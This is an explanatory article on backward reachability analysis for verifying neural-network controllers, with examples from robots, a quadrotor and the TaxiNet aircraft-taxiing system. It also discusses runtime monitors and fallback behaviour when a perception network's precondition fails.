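### Results on robots and a quadrotor

Most tools work forwards instead, calculating where the vehicle can go from its starting positions. In an example from Rober and colleagues, a robot starts to the left of an obstacle and passes above or below it, depending on exactly where it starts. A single convex shape that contains both routes also contains the obstacle, so forward analysis can't prove safety. Backward analysis proved the robot was safe in 2 seconds.

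In a second version, the network chose a speed and a heading, and the backward sets revealed a fault. The network gave the heading as an angle from 0 to 2π, where both ends mean "right". The correct angle is close to 0 just above the horizontal axis and close to 2π just below it. The output of a ReLU network is continuous, so somewhere in between the angle must be π, which means "left". A robot to the right of the obstacle would then drive straight into it. The robot was safe for the nine steps analysed because it started on the left. If the angles had run from −π to π, the fault would have been on the left, where the robot started.

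The largest example is a linear model of a quadrotor with six state variables. Dividing each variable's range into five gives 15,625 boxes, and the original analysis took 3,796 seconds. The new version took 28 seconds, mainly because it samples states that reach the obstacle and splits only the boxes that still make the estimate too large. The first backward set lay inside T, so one step was enough for the proof. However, T contains only states in which the speed along each axis is at most 1, so the proof doesn't rule out collisions at higher speeds.

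### Disturbances and newer results

Wind can make the same state lead to different next states, so the loop becomes nondeterministic. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes states that *may* reach a set from states that *must* reach it. For an obstacle, a tool over-approximates the states that may reach it, so starting outside the result is a sufficient precondition for avoiding the obstacle in any wind. For a goal, the tool under-approximates the states that must reach it, so starting inside the result is a sufficient precondition for reaching the goal.

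For obstacles, they repeat the refinement from the wall example until the box stops shrinking noticeably. Michael Everett and colleagues had proposed this for linear systems, and Akinwande and colleagues extended it to nonlinear ones. The table compares it with the nonlinear method of Rober and colleagues over five steps, using the medium-sized controllers:

| System | State variables | Earlier method | With refinement | Reduction in volume |
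|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart | 4 | 1.1 s | 5.2 s | 3.4 times |
| Car | 4 | 4,981 s | 125 s | 40 times |
| Aircraft attitude | 6 | 1,903 s | 1,060 s | about 3,000 times |

The earlier method often ran out of time on the two harder systems and returned loose bounds, so part of the gap is due to the time limit.

For goals, the paper's most successful method resembles learning a precondition from test runs. It samples states, labels each one by whether forward analysis proves that it reaches the goal, and fits a box among the good samples. The tool accepts the box only if a final forward analysis proves that every state in it reaches the goal. The method found valid sets for the car and the aircraft, where an earlier tool had found none, but it took about an hour and a half for the aircraft.

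Akinwande and colleagues also combine the two directions, so that a forward analysis from the start meets a short backward analysis from the obstacle or goal. On the medium-sized car controller, the combined method proved both properties in 521 seconds, compared with 1,158 for forward analysis alone. On the aircraft, it took 10,808 seconds compared with 5,823, because it needs a separate run for each property, while a single forward run can prove both. I would therefore try the combination when forward analysis is too slow, but not use it by default.

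*BernBRS* (Albool and Shoukry, 2026) computes inner and outer sets together for networks that use polynomials instead of ReLUs. It merges the controller of Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot, with a linearised model of the robot to form a single network, so that a backward set for the loop becomes an ordinary preimage. It also bounds preimages for a polynomial network trained to imitate part of TinyBERT, a small language model. In both cases the guarantees cover only the substitute network, whose agreement with the original is checked by testing.

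Engineers can also compute the backward sets before training the controller. *Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets* (2025) uses them to guide the training.

### Leaving out the perception network

All these methods need a formula for the next state. If the network's input is a camera image, the formula would have to include the camera, the weather and everything in view. *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2022) computes backward sets for an aircraft-taxiing system that includes the camera and network. This system had more unsafe starting positions near the runway's edges than one with perfect vision, and the network sometimes treated a runway marking as the centre line. The results depend on the scene and the light, and the example used morning light.

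In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) leave out the camera and the network, and ask which sequences of network outputs would keep the rest of the system safe. The answer, called the weakest assumption, is a precondition for the controller and the aircraft and a postcondition for the network.

The case study is TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing network with 24 layers. It takes a picture of the taxiway and estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading relative to that line. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the line and keep its heading within 35 degrees of it. The simplest model divides position into left, middle and right, and heading into left, straight and right, which gives nine possible estimates. The controller turns each estimate into one of three commands.

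The calculation treats the rest of the system as a finite set of states:

1. Let the estimates be anything at all, and mark the states in which the aircraft breaks a safety rule.
2. Work backwards from those states, and also mark any state from which the aircraft breaks a rule whatever the network does next.
3. Hide everything the monitor can't observe, such as the true position. If several states then look alike and one of them is marked, mark them all.
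4. Remove the marked states. The sequences of estimates that remain are the weakest assumption.

For the simplest model, the assumption has seven states. Four of them are below, and the other three are mirror images:

| True position and heading | Safe commands | Estimates that produce them |
|---|---|---|
| Middle, straight | any | 9 of 9 |
| Right, pointing right | turn left | 3 of 9 |
| Right, straight | turn left or go straight | 6 of 9 |
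| Middle, pointing left | turn right or go straight | 6 of 9 |

So the network doesn't always have to be correct. If the aircraft is on the right and pointing right, the estimate "middle, pointing right" is wrong but harmless, because the controller still turns left. Engineers can test the network against such rules on labelled images. Păsăreanu and colleagues say their industry partner uses the rules to help write the network's requirements.

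The method depends only on the number of possible outputs, not on the network's size. With 303 outputs, the assumption had 301 states and took 82 seconds to compute.

### A monitor that relies on the model

During operation, nobody knows the aircraft's true position, so Păsăreanu and colleagues build a monitor that reads only the estimates and aborts the run when one violates the assumption.

The monitor guarantees safety even if every estimate is wrong, because the model is deterministic and the starting position is known. The estimates determine the commands, and the commands determine where the aircraft is. In each of the seven models, the assumption has exactly as many states as there are safe combinations of position and heading that the aircraft can reach. The monitor is in effect tracking the position from the commands alone. On a real taxiway, wind or a slippery surface would make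 the tracked position drift from the actual one, and the guarantee would no longer hold.

Păsăreanu and colleagues also used TaxiNet's error rates on 11,108 images to calculate how often the monitor would abort a run. The probability of an abort approaches 1 as the run gets longer, though more slowly for a more accurate version of the network. The error rates in their published code show why aborts are likely. When the aircraft is in the middle and pointing straight, the network causes an unnecessary right turn 29% of the time. This takes the aircraft to the right side, where only three estimates are safe. The network gives one of those three 74% of the time, and the monitor aborts the other 26%.

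### When the condition fails in operation

An aircraft can't reject a camera image the way a method can reject a bad argument, by throwing an exception, because the aircraft keeps moving and the controller has to issue some command.

When an image fails the precondition, a system can take another picture, as in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023). The system there checks each image against rules extracted from TaxiNet, and 82.1% of the images pass. After a set number of failures in a row, it aborts or enters a fail-safe mode, for example by slowing down and alerting an operator.

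In the analysis, every reading has the same 17.9% chance of failing. Three failures in a row would occur at about 0.6% of steps, which still makes an abort 44% likely within 100 steps. In practice, failures will probably cluster, because two pictures taken a moment apart show the same light and markings. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) reports that TaxiNet performs very differently in bright and dark conditions. Taking another picture may help with a brief sensor fault, but it won't help when the failure is due to the light at dusk.

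It makes more sense to check lasting conditions before the aircraft moves. *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023) studies vision-based landing under different levels of ambient light and positions of the sun. An operator can check both before a flight, which isn't possible for a condition on pixels. The system then has something like a caller again, since the operator can decide not to use it.

If the condition fails on the way, the system needs a fallback, which has its own precondition. Braking works only if there is enough room to stop, and handing control to a pilot works only if the pilot has time to react. A monitor therefore has to act before the vehicle reaches a state from which the fallback would fail, and finding those states is another backward reachability problem. The TaxiNet model is too coarse to show whether the monitor acts in time. The monitor can abort when the aircraft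 is on the right and pointing right, but "right" covers everything from 2.7 to 8 metres from the centre line. An aircraft at 3 metres probably has room to stop, but one at 7.9 metres may not.
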